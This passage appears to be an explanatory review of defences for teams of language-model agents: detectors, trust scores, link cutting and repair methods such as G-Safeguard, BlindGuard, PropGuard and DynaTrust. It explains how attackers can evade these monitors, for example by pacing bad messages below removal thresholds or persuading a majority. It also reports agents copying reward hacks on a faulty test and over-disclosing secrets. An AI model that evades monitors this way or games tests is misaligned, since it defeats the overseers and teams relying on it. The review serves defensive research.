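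But an attacker can easily stay under the limit. The detector caught 83.6% of the intercepted messages, so even an agent that always misbehaves is flagged only slightly more often than the limit allows. If an attacker sends a bad message half the time, at random, its average flag rate is about 45%, and its chance of crossing the limit in any given run of 20 queries is about 1 in 3,000. It could stay in the team for a long time, with only the message filter to restrain it.

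He and colleagues argue that the record would expose an attacker who behaved well at first and then turned bad, but they didn't test this. They also consider it unrealistic for an attacker to refine its messages against the detector, because the detector runs inside the team's own system. But they have published their code, and Llama 3.1 is free to download, so an attacker could practise on a copy.

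### How interception makes a sound agent look malicious

In distributed computing terms, the interception attack compromises the links between agents rather than the agents themselves. The appendix describes an attacker who intercepts the messages between a chosen victim and the other agents, and alters them so that the team refuses its task. The attacker doesn't change the victim's model, memory or instructions.

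Yet He and colleagues report a 100% agent detection rate for this attack, and they define that rate as the share of malicious agents that the system identifies. They don't discuss the mismatch. The explanation below is an inference from their descriptions of the attack and the record.

The system records each message under the agent that sent it, so when the attacker alters a message from the victim and the detector flags it, the flag counts against the victim. After 20 queries, more than 80% of the victim's messages have flags, and the system removes the victim. The attack then stops because every link the attacker was altering began or ended at a removed agent. On this reading, the fall to 1.8% shows that removing the agent at one end of a bad link disables the link, but not that the system found the culprit.

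The researchers repeated the attack on MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes software. They intercepted the messages of the product manager, the architect, the project manager and the engineer in turn. Each time, the record wrongly identified the agent whose messages were intercepted as compromised. A team that acted on the record would have removed its only engineer, whose own work was sound, and the attacker could then have intercepted the architect's messages instead.

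Counting refusals also misses part of the harm. Once the victim is gone, the rest of the team no longer refuses to answer, but the refusal count doesn't measure how many of the team's answers are right.

Other sound agents may be at risk too. In a chain, the agent just before the victim sends messages only to the victim. If the attacker also alters those messages, that agent's record will look as bad as the victim's. Such a mistake wouldn't lower the 100% rate, which measures only the share of supposed culprits that the system found. He and colleagues report wrongful removals only for teams without an attacker.

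The same flags would be more informative if the system recorded them by link. A compromised agent can directly corrupt only what it sends, whereas this attacker also alters what the victim receives. Flags on messages in both directions would therefore be a reason to suspect the links. They wouldn't be proof, because a compromised agent can mislead its neighbours, whose replies to it may then be rightly flagged too. If the attacker altered only the victim's outgoing messages, the flags would be the same as those for a compromised agent.

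Signatures or MIRROR's vote over several routes could reveal the tampering, and a team that runs such a check first can avoid counting altered messages against the sender. One of the other attacks rewrites a victim's messages to insert false information. Here too, the agent is compromised if the rewriting happens inside its own software, while the link is compromised if it happens after the message has left.

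### Tracing influence back from the final answer

Wu and colleagues don't assess the quality of a message. They look at how the receiver reacted to it, which makes the link the natural unit for their scores. Their method, Backward Propagation Detection, first removes the loops from a conversation by treating each agent in each round as a separate point. Researcher in round 1 is one point and Researcher in round 2 is another, so every link leads forward in time. The calculation then runs in the opposite direction:

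1. A language model outside the team compares each message with what the receiver wrote next. It scores the link 1 if the receiver agreed, −1 if it disagreed and 0 if it was neutral.
2. In the last round, each agent scores 1 if its answer matches the team's final answer and −1 if it doesn't.
3. For each earlier round, the software multiplies the score of each of an agent's outgoing links by the score of the receiver. The average of these products is the agent's score for that round.
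4. An agent's overall score is its average over all rounds.
5. The software calculates the average gap between each agent's overall score and everyone else's. It flags any agent with an average gap of 1.5 or more, where the maximum is 2.
6. It deletes the messages that flagged agents sent.

For example, three agents have two rounds of discussion to decide whether a package is safe. The agents are Coder, Reviewer and a compromised Researcher, and each talks to the other two. In round 1, Coder and Reviewer call the package malicious, and Researcher calls it safe.

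Suppose that nobody changes position, so the majority's final answer is "malicious". In round 2, Coder and Reviewer score 1 and Researcher scores −1. Coder's round 1 message went to Reviewer, who agreed, and to Researcher, who disagreed. Coder's score for that round is therefore

½ × [(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1)] = 1.

Disagreement from an agent on the losing side counts in Coder's favour. Coder and Reviewer each score 1. Two agents on the winning side disagreed with Researcher's message, so it scores ½ × [(−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1)] = −1. These are also the agents' overall scores. Researcher's average gap from the other agents' scores is 2, which is above the limit, while Coder and Reviewer each have an average gap of 1.

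The result changes if Researcher wins somebody over:

| Whom Researcher persuades | Coder: score and gap | Reviewer: score and gap | Researcher: score and gap | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 and 2 | Researcher |
| Reviewer | −1 and 1.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 | Coder and Researcher |
| Both | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | nobody |

In the middle row, only Coder kept the right answer, but the method flags both Coder and the attacker because it measures only how far each agent stands apart from the rest. Larger teams are safer in this respect. With five agents and two rounds, the method flags only the attacker if the attacker persuades one or two of the other four. If the attacker persuades three or more, no agent reaches the limit.

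Wu and colleagues expect a successful attacker to stand out because its influence gives it an unusually high score. This works only while enough agents still disagree. Their experiments use three rounds, and if everyone accepts the attacker's answer by the third, every agent scores 1 for that round. Overall scores can then range only from −1/3 to 1, so the largest possible gap is 4/3, below the limit of 1.5.

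### How well backward propagation works

Such complete victories seem to have been uncommon in the experiments. Wu and colleagues gave teams of GPT-4o agents multiple-choice questions in five subjects, while one agent argued for wrong answers with plausible explanations. One layout had five equal agents, and the other had five answerers and two advisers.

| | Five equal agents | Answerers and advisers |
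|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no attack | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Right answers, attack without defence | 76.3% | 78.6% |
| Right answers, G-Safeguard | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Right answers, backward propagation | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| Detection accuracy, G-Safeguard | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| Detection accuracy, backward propagation | 90.7% | 93.3% |

Backward propagation had a modest advantage over G-Safeguard here, but the advantage grew when the attacker imitated other agents' replies and made small changes to their meaning. Its detection accuracy was then 94% to 95%, compared with 81% to 83% for G-Safeguard. An attacker can copy another agent's wording, but it has less control over how the other agents respond.

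Passing the scores backwards also improved detection. Accuracy fell to about 85% when the defence simply flagged the agent whose messages met the most disagreement. The whole defence added about 10% to the running time. To check the outside scorer, GPT-4o, people rated 50 of the same exchanges and agreed with its scores 98% of the time. This shows that the scorer recognises agreement reliably, but not that agreement is a reliable sign of honesty.

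The limit needs careful tuning. When it was lowered from 1.5 to 1.3, detection rose to 96%, but the team lost useful messages and its accuracy fell from 87% to 84%. At 1.7, the method detected only 47% of attackers, and accuracy fell to 82%. A limit that suits five agents in three rounds may not suit a different number of agents or rounds, because both affect the gaps.

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers that knew the team's layout, the scoring method and the current scores. These attackers could, for example, alternate between right and wrong answers. Detection accuracy fell to 81% or 82%, but the team's answers were only two or three percentage points less accurate than under an ordinary attack. When the method missed the attacker, it often flagged an easily misled agent that was passing on the attacker's error. Silencing that agent still limited the damage.

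The method loses much of the information in the link scores by averaging them. Suppose Researcher tells Coder the truth, lies to Reviewer, and ends with the right answer itself. Coder agrees with Researcher and Reviewer doesn't, so the link to Coder scores 1 and the link to Reviewer scores −1. These average to zero for round 1, and Researcher's overall score is 0.5. Coder and Reviewer each score 1 overall, so Researcher's gap is only 0.5 and the method doesn't flag it. The scores would be the same if Researcher were honest and someone had altered its message to Reviewer.

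The calculation also needs a final answer, so it can repair a discussion only after the discussion has finished. This is soon enough if Deployer waits for the verdict before releasing a program, but too late to stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a file during the discussion.

### Learning from labelled attacks

G-Safeguard checks the team at the end of each round, so it can intervene earlier. It converts each agent's replies into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and does the same for the messages on each link. A graph neural network then combines each agent's vector with the vectors of the agents that send to it and of the links they use, and estimates the probability that an attacker has compromised the agent. Before the next round, the system cuts the outgoing links of high-risk agents, so they can still receive messages but can't send them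 to other agents.

The link vectors let the network take account of what each agent received as well as what it said. But the training labels apply to agents, so the network learns to classify whether an agent is under attack and has no separate category for a sound agent with a bad link.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, knowing which agents were attackers, and then tested it on teams that ran on other models. In the table, attack success means the share of agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly, so it includes ordinary mistakes. The misinformation attack used commonsense questions, and the tool attack was meant to make agents misuse their tools. All the results are for teams whose links were chosen at random.

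| Model | Misinformation, at the start | Misinformation, after three rounds | With G-Safeguard | Tool attack, after three rounds | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.0% | 44.1% | 21.6% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 53.6% | 36.8% | 65.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.6% | 41.1% | 27.2% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% | 76.3% | 32.2% | 50.0% | 26.7% |

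The misinformation results are impressive, with the defence keeping the error rate within two percentage points of its starting value for three of the five models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the defence contains an attack but does not prevent it, because some agents have already succumbed by the time it identifies the attacker.

The detector transfers unevenly to other models. Against the tool attack, it worked very well for GPT-4o-mini, which produced the detector's training data. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it, and the same happened in the chain, tree and star layouts. This may be because the detector cut off uncompromised agents whose messages were helping the others resist, but the published figures don't establish this.

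Team size caused less difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained a version on teams of eight agents and used it on teams of 20 to 80 without retraining. With 80 agents, it reduced the attack success rate after three rounds from 22.8% to 2.2%. The hardest case was the team of 65, where the rate fell from 50.8% to 11.5%.

### Learning from normal behaviour only

A detector that learns from labelled attacks may fail against a new kind of attack. BlindGuard needs no labelled attacks because it trains only on conversations without attackers. It represents each agent by three vectors, which encode the agent's own reply, the average of its neighbours' replies and the average of the whole team's replies.

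Since the training data contain no attackers, Miao and colleagues create artificial ones. They pick some agents at random and add noise to the vectors that represent their replies, which is much easier than writing thousands of plausible malicious messages. A small neural network learns to place normal agents close together and the altered agents far from them. In use, the system compares every agent with the rest of the team and treats the least similar ones as compromised.

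The detection score is the chance that the system ranks a compromised agent as more suspicious than a sound one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for an attack that plants false information in agents' memories. The second column gives G-Safeguard's score after training that included this kind of attack, and the third gives its score after training only on prompt injection.

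| Layout | G-Safeguard, familiar attack | G-Safeguard, new attack | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.7% | 59.6% | 73.3% |
| Tree | 93.8% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Star | 96.4% | 64.0% | 75.6% |
| Random | 95.6% | 60.4% | 78.2% |

Labels therefore help a lot against familiar attacks but little against unfamiliar ones, while BlindGuard does moderately well against both. A team could run a detector trained on labels alongside BlindGuard, but it would have to decide what to do when the two disagreed.

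BlindGuard had a large advantage in these tests because every attack compromised exactly three agents and the system always flagged the three most suspicious. In a real team, the number of attackers is unknown. If there are none, this rule will cut off three sound agents. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which removes this problem. It worked about as well in some tests but was weaker in others. For the memory attack in a random layout, attack success after three rounds was 15.0% with the threshold and 8.7% with the top-three rule, compared with 24.0% without a defence.

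Miao and colleagues also tested two ways to mislead the detector. In the first, a compromised agent draws attention to itself to divert suspicion from its partners. In a random layout, attack success after three rounds was 30.8% without a defence, 19.7% with G-Safeguard and 17.6% with BlindGuard. In the second, attackers imitate the reasoning behind a correct answer while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard still ranked them as more suspicious than uncompromised agents 76% to 84% of the time, about as often as it did ordinary attackers. Miao and colleagues call this a simple adaptive attack, and a more patient adversary might do better.

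The paper describes cutting a suspected agent's links in both directions, but its formula removes only the outgoing ones. The difference matters if the agent is not compromised, because it needs its incoming links to keep up with the conversation and rejoin later.

### Honest outliers and rare attacks

BlindGuard and backward propagation both look for agents that differ from the rest, so they depend on most of the team being honest. If attackers are in the majority and agree with one another, the honest agents become the outliers. Wu and colleagues state that their method does not cover attacks by too many agents. A-Trust is less vulnerable to this problem because it judges each message by its content. When He and colleagues compromised three of the four agents, A-Trust still caught at least 75% of the bad messages.

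Agents can also differ because they have different jobs. In most of these experiments, all the agents answer the same question, so a reply that stands out is suspicious. In the example team, a good Reviewer often disagrees with Coder, and its messages don't resemble anyone else's. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on agents with assigned roles, and it recognised attackers with more than 80% accuracy. But those agents were answering quiz questions, where a wrong answer is easier to define than a bad plan or a careless review.

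The models in these experiments are much weaker than those that run agents today, and the effect of that gap is hard to predict. When He and colleagues used GPT-4o for the agents and kept the small Llama model as the judge, the judge still caught 79% to 89% of bad messages. This suggests that a detector needn't be as capable as the agents it monitors. Miao and colleagues gave the agents a weaker model, Qwen3-8B. BlindGuard ranked suspects about as well as before, but in a random layout attack success rose from 30% to 46% because the weaker agents were easier to mislead. The same detector can therefore allow very different amounts of harm, depending on how readily the other agents believe the bad messages it misses.

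Most of the attackers also misbehaved at every opportunity, which gave the detectors plenty of evidence. EigenTrust can't deal with an attacker that sends one bad message in every hundred, and an agent record would have just as much trouble exposing it. At the rates in the StrategyQA test, A-Trust would flag about 8.0% of this attacker's messages, compared with 7.2% of a sound agent's. No practical removal rule could separate the two, so the team's safety would depend on the filter catching the bad message itself.

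## Misled agents, and whether to cut a link or remove an agent

A bad message that gets past the filter can turn its receiver into another source of bad messages. If Researcher convinces Coder that a malicious package is safe, Coder adds the package to the program, defends the choice to Reviewer and sends the result to Deployer. No attacker controls Coder, and it would have done good work with a better Researcher. But anyone who judges Coder by its output will see an agent that ships malicious code.

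### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much an agent's conduct depends on its neighbours. The experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code aimed at the faulty test to make it pass.

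Working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents when the record contained only honest work.

A larger experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and no label showed whether the system had accepted a submission. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first copies appeared, 30% of agents were cheating if the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

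All of this cheating happened on one of the two problems in the network experiment. None of the 3,055 submissions on the other problem broke the rule. Vaid's smaller experiments are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to copy it, because most of these experiments covered 14 problems and changed only what the agents saw.

Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the record still showed the rejected code, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent warned them, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. Deleting rejected work from the record might help more, but Vaid didn't test this.

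### What one score means for such an agent

Suppose Coder runs on GPT-5.6 Luna and has worked alone on 100 of these problems, cheating on seven. The counting formula gives it a score of 94/102, or 0.92, which accurately summarises its past work. If Coder then joins a team whose record shows an accepted cheat, it will probably cheat on more than 90 of the next 100 problems. The score is almost useless for predicting this because the formula assumes a stable rate of good outcomes, and Coder's rate depends on what it receives.

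Link-level trust has the same weakness. The value w(*i*,*j*) describes what *j* sends to *i*, but when *j* has been misled, the problem comes from something *j* received. If Researcher misleads Coder, Reviewer and Deployer both get bad code, and both lower their trust in Coder. Researcher is at fault, but the agreement between Reviewer and Deployer looks like good evidence against Coder. The fault would show in Researcher's column only if somebody checked Researcher's reports.

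A team could instead keep two scores for Coder, one for its work on sound input and one for how it reacts to bad input. The second score does seem to reflect the agent itself, or at least its model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

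### Treating attackers and infected agents differently

INFA-Guard, the defence by Zhou and colleagues, treats misled agents as a separate category. An agent counts as infected if no attacker controls it, its first answer was right, and a later answer is wrong. Earlier detectors such as G-Safeguard cut off the attackers but overlooked the infected agents. In one comparison, leaving infected agents untreated raised the share of misbehaving agents by 11% in an attack on agents' memories and by 30% in an attack through their tools.

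INFA-Guard works as follows:

1. After each round, the software represents an agent's latest reply, the change since its previous reply, and the average of all its replies. The change is useful because an infected agent starts out right and then switches, whereas an attacker is usually wrong from the start.
2. A graph neural network estimates two probabilities for each agent, one that it is an attacker and one that it is infected.
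3. The software checks these estimates against the links. An infection has to come from a neighbour, so an apparently infected agent with no suspicious neighbour needs an explanation. The software clears the agent if it is far from any known attacker and its probability of infection isn't rising. Otherwise, it blames the most suspicious neighbour.
4. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be one. Infected agents stay in place, and a separate language model rewrites their replies.

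The third step can fail when an agent misbehaves without a neighbour's influence. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Their instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and that sentence seems to have been enough to make them cheat. Those agents were neither attackers nor infected, so INFA-Guard has no category for them.

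The fourth step copies everything about the chosen agent, including its role. This does no harm when all agents answer the same quiz question, as in most of the tests. In the example team, copying the role could replace a compromised Coder with a second Reviewer and leave no agent to write the program.

### Tracing the path of a falsehood

Rewriting a reply doesn't correct earlier work that depended on the same falsehood. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is therefore designed to find where the falsehood entered and redo everything that followed. Like the backward propagation method of Wu and colleagues, it treats each agent in each round as a separate point. It links each point to the agents that used its message in the next round and to the same agent's next state.

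1. A small neural network reads only the replies and gives each point a risk score.
2. Starting from the three riskiest points, a language model called the inspector examines neighbouring points one at a time. It can see the messages each agent received, its memory and the output of its tools. It decides where to look next and when to stop.
3. Another model judges whether each point the inspector visited is harmful, and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
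4. The software treats a harmful point as a source if no other harmful point leads to it.
5. It repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a memory or running a tool again. It then replays the later steps in order, so that the affected agents can redo their work from corrected input.

Suppose Researcher's memory contains a false statement about the date-handling package. PropGuard would clean that memory, have Researcher write a new report, and then have Coder and Reviewer repeat the work that relied on the old report. All three agents would stay on the team.

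The first risk scores can be highest for the wrong agents. In one case study, an attacker had poisoned some agents' memories, but the three highest scores all belonged to honest agents that had believed the falsehood. Removing the highest-scoring agents would have left the poisoned ones in place. The inspector instead traced the falsehood back from the honest agents to all its sources, though it wrongly counted one honest agent among them. After the repair, the team gave the right answer.

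Step 3 could also help to identify a compromised link. If a message made the receiver's state harmful but the sender's state is sound, someone may have altered the message on the way. This is an inference from the design, because Yan and colleagues tested attacks on prompts, memories and tools, not on links.

### Results for the two methods

Attack success here means the share of agents that misbehave or answer wrongly, as in the tests of G-Safeguard. The table shows results after three rounds for teams of GPT-4o-mini agents with randomly chosen links. Zhou and colleagues ran the January test, and Yan and colleagues ran the May test.

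| Attack | January, no defence | January, INFA-Guard | May, no defence | May, INFA-Guard | May, PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, commonsense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Misleading prompts, academic questions | 41.0% | 15.0% | 44.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Misuse of tools | 67.5% | 2.1% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Poisoned memories | 38.3% | 6.1% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

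Both methods greatly reduced the number of misbehaving agents, but it is less certain which works better. With INFA-Guard, 2.1% of agents misbehaved in the tool attack when its designers ran the test, but 17.7% misbehaved when a rival method's designers ran it. The undefended teams also behaved differently in the two tests, so the conditions weren't the same.

Some of INFA-Guard's improvement may also come from having a stronger model answer the questions. Its rewriting model, GPT-4o, was stronger than the agents it corrected and was instructed to give the correct answer. PropGuard used GPT-4o-mini, the same model as its agents, for diagnosis and repair.

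Yan and colleagues also compared repair with cutting off the suspect points. The figures below show how often most of the team answered correctly or resisted the attack.

| Attack | Cutting off suspect points | Repair and replay |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, commonsense questions | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Misuse of tools | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Poisoned memories | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Cutting off a suspect agent also removes its useful contributions, which probably explains much of the difference. But a replay can only redo work inside the team, so if Deployer has already released the program, correcting Researcher's memory won't withdraw it.

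### Five responses to a false report

Suppose Coder has received the false report about the date-handling package from Researcher, and the team doesn't know how it came about. The team could discount the link from Researcher to Coder, cut that link, cut all of Researcher's outgoing links, remove Researcher, or replace it. The table assumes the worst case, that an attacker controls Researcher.

| Response | Harm that can continue | Work the team loses |
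|---|---|---|
| Discount the link to Coder | Coder may still act on a false report, and Reviewer still relies fully on Researcher | Time spent on extra checks |
| Cut the link to Coder | Researcher can still mislead Reviewer, and through it the rest of the team | Coder's documentation and package advice |
| Cut both outgoing links | Researcher can still misuse its own tools | All new research |
| Remove Researcher | Other agents may still repeat what it told them | All new research and Researcher's memory |
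| Replace Researcher | As with removal, and the replacement may be compromised in the same way | Researcher's memory and some time |

A discount works well for numbers, which Coder can average, but less well for a decision to install a package, because Coder must either install it or not. For such decisions, a low score has to trigger a specific action, such as scanning the package or getting a second opinion.

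Cutting the link from Researcher to Coder also leaves an indirect route open. Researcher can tell Reviewer that the package is safe, Reviewer can tell Planner, and Planner can tell Coder to use it. By then the advice has passed through two agents that Coder has no reason to doubt. Cutting both of Researcher's outgoing links, as G-Safeguard would, closes this route.

If the fault is in the link, however, cutting the link is enough. Removing Researcher would also stop the altered messages, but the team would lose a sound agent and Reviewer would lose good reports. Since Coder can't tell from the false report alone whether the fault is in the link or in Researcher, there is a good argument for cutting the link first. In either case, this stops false reports from reaching Coder directly, and it disrupts the team less than removal and is easy to reverse.

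The team should then check what Researcher has been sending to Reviewer. If those reports are false too, tampering on the link to Coder can't be the whole explanation, and the team has a much stronger reason to cut Researcher off. Until the team has checked, Reviewer should treat Researcher's reports with caution.

None of the five responses corrects what Researcher has already sent. Coder's program still contains the package, and Coder's memory still records the package as safe. If the team now notices Coder's bad output and cuts Coder's outgoing links, it loses its only programmer because of another agent's false claim. The team would do better to correct Coder's memory and have Coder repeat the affected work, as PropGuard does.

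### DynaTrust's weighted penalty

DynaTrust, the defence by Li and colleagues, is designed to replace sleeper agents, which behave well until something triggers them to attack. A small language model first screens every instruction agents send each other. If an instruction isn't clearly harmless, a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise judges it.

Each juror estimates the risk and states its confidence in that estimate. An estimate above 0.85 counts as a vote to block, and each vote's weight is the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence. Suppose Planner votes to block with trust and confidence both at 0.9, for a weight of 0.81, while Researcher and Reviewer vote to pass with weights of 0.30 and 0.40. Blocking gets 0.81/1.51, or 54%, of the total weight, so one confident juror can outweigh two who are less sure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that malicious agents could defeat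 this system if they dominated a jury.

DynaTrust then uses the verdict to update the sender's trust score, α/(α + β), where α is the running total for safe actions and β is the total for unsafe ones. A safe action adds *c* to α, and an unsafe one adds *c* × Ψ to β. The factor *c* is larger for critical tasks, and Ψ is the penalty for unsafe actions.

Li and colleagues say only that Ψ is much greater than 1. The run below uses assumed values of 10 for Ψ and 1 for *c*. It starts with α = 1 and β = 0, because DynaTrust gives new agents a score of 1.

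| Coder's actions | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 safe | 21 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 unsafe | 21 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 10 safe | 31 | 10 | 0.76 |
| 3 unsafe | 31 | 40 | 0.44 |
| 3 unsafe | 31 | 70 | 0.31 |
| 1 unsafe | 31 | 80 | 0.28 |

One unsafe action lowers the score by 0.32, and ten safe actions afterwards raise it by only 0.08. Even so, Coder's score falls below the cut-off of 0.3 only after eight unsafe actions, because Coder had a long record of safe ones.

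An attacker can also pace itself. If a share *p* of its actions receives an unsafe verdict, its score settles at

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Ψ*p*).

With Ψ = 10, an agent that DynaTrust catches in one action out of six settles at a score of 0.33 and stays in the team. The score settles below 0.3 only if DynaTrust catches more than about 19% of the agent's actions. DynaTrust can still block each unsafe instruction that it catches, so an attacker that stays in the team doesn't necessarily succeed.

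The published case study also shows a slow response, which is deliberate. Over 100 turns, 20 of which were attacks, the compromised coder's score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between. DynaTrust isolated the coder only at turn 69, when its score had fallen to 0.226.

### How well DynaTrust performed

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on four systems for building agent teams, each with five language models. The teams received five ordinary programming tasks for every malicious trigger. The comparison below includes AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, and a "zero-trust" rule that isolates an agent after its first failed check.

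| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| AgentShield | 48.7% | not given | not given |
| Zero-trust rule | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These figures exclude attacks that the underlying models refused. DynaTrust blocked almost as many attacks as the zero-trust rule and caused very little disruption. It also blocked nearly twice as many as AgentShield, but that comparison is incomplete without AgentShield's false alarm rate.

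The trust record accounts for part of the success. Without it, the screening model and jury blocked 75% to 88% of attacks, depending on the team and model, and wrongly flagged 4% to 11% of ordinary tasks. With it, they blocked 85% to 99% and wrongly flagged 1% to 4%.

DynaTrust probably replaced few sound agents, though the false-alarm rate doesn't show how many. Even if one agent acted once per task and received every false alarm, a rate of 2.2% would leave its score at about 0.82 with Ψ = 10.

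### When a replica inherits the fault

A replica with a clean memory helps if the fault was in the old memory. Vaid's experiments support this. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, although the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The fresh agent cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't.

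The fresh agents also started with an empty record, but DynaTrust's new Coder would still hear from the same Researcher. If the Researcher or a shared record had misled the old Coder, the same source could mislead the new one. A doctored web page would deceive a new Researcher as easily as the old one, and a compromised link would also alter a replica's messages.

A fault in the underlying model is worse because every copy has it. Someone could train a model to write malicious code whenever a certain phrase appears, and clearing the replica's memory wouldn't remove that training. DynaTrust's replica also inherits the old agent's role description, so the team needs a clean copy in case an attacker has changed it.

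The experiments don't test these cases. Li and colleagues designated some coders as attackers and used a separate language model to write the attackers' malicious instructions. A new coder that wasn't designated an attacker was therefore sound by design.

In the numerical run, a replica's score would fall from 1 to 1/11, about 0.09, if it misbehaved on its first action, and DynaTrust would replace it too. A series of short-lived replicas would be a strong sign that the fault lies elsewhere. The team could then try a different model, route or source of information, changing one at a time to find out which helped.

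### More trust and more exposure

A team can avoid some of these replacements by changing what an agent is allowed to do. But trust can make agents careless with information. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this in 1,488 conversations between two agents. One agent, the custodian, held sensitive information, and the other asked for help with a task. In one of the 19 scenarios, a manager decided whether to give an employee the password to a burning gold warehouse.

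The researchers set the custodian's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. This is link-level trust, but they did not calculate it from past behaviour. They described the relationship in words in the scenarios, for instance by telling the manager that it trusted the employee very much or not at all.

The main measure was the share of conversations in which the custodian disclosed more than the task required. For teams built with the AgentScope framework, the averages were:

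| Custodian's model | Trust of 0.1 | Trust of 0.5 | Trust of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Exposure rose with trust for every model, but it also depended on the surrounding software. With DeepSeek, the AutoGen framework had an exposure rate of 38% even at the lowest level of trust. Urgent or unusual requests led to more exposure (41%) than obvious impersonation (20%), probably because an obvious attack makes the model more cautious.

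Xu and colleagues conclude that more trust also raised task success, but their evidence is weak. The success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B, 5%, 22% and 71%, are identical to its exposure rates, and the chart they cite plots exposure. A custodian who shares more plausibly completes more tasks, but these figures don't show that.

They also tested two defences. One divided a secret among several custodians, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. At the highest level of trust, this reduced Llama-3-8B's exposure, the share of cases in which the requester obtained too much information, from 71% to 38%. At the lowest, exposure rose from 5% to 15%, because the extra messages counted as slight disclosures. The other added a guardian agent to check what the custodian was about to say, and reduced the 71% to 36%.

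### Permissions that follow the evidence

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* proposes to stop agents from gaining power by seeming trustworthy. It gives each agent five scores instead of one. They measure whether its statements are reliable and whether it cooperates, keeps to its role, is accountable to other agents, and follows the institution's rules.

Each score uses a weighted count like DynaTrust's, with a penalty of 3 in the main example, and gives older evidence less weight over time. The score of an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, and the score of one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

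A low score for reliability also reduces the other four. If *T*ₖ is a more basic score and *C* is how much another score depends on it, the method multiplies the other score by

1 − *C*(1 − *T*ₖ).

Suppose Coder is still polite and cooperative, with a behaviour score of 0.82, but its statements have become unreliable and score only 0.13. If *C* is 0.8, the behaviour score falls to 0.82 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.87), or about 0.25, so politeness and cooperation no longer make up for unreliable statements.

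The method then combines the five results into an average that stays close to the lowest one. Each permission has its own threshold for this average and can require minimum values for particular scores. Coder might need 0.55 to send a program to Deployer but much less to suggest a change to Reviewer. The system rechecks the thresholds at every step, so Coder can lose the first permission and keep the second.

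Software outside the agents enforces these limits, as with per-request authorisation. But in the study by Xu and colleagues, the custodian decided what to disclose after reading how much it trusted the requester.

The supporting evidence is only a numerical simulation of a single agent, without language models. After 80 steps, the agent's reliability fell from about 90% to 30% while it remained cooperative. Across 400 runs, the system revoked the agent's high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average.

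That speed probably depends on how close the agent was to the threshold beforehand. With the simulation's settings, three steps would lower the reliability score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, so the combined score must have been only slightly above the threshold of 0.55 when the trouble began. An honest agent that close to the threshold might lose its permission after a little bad luck, but the paper gives no rate for such mistakes.

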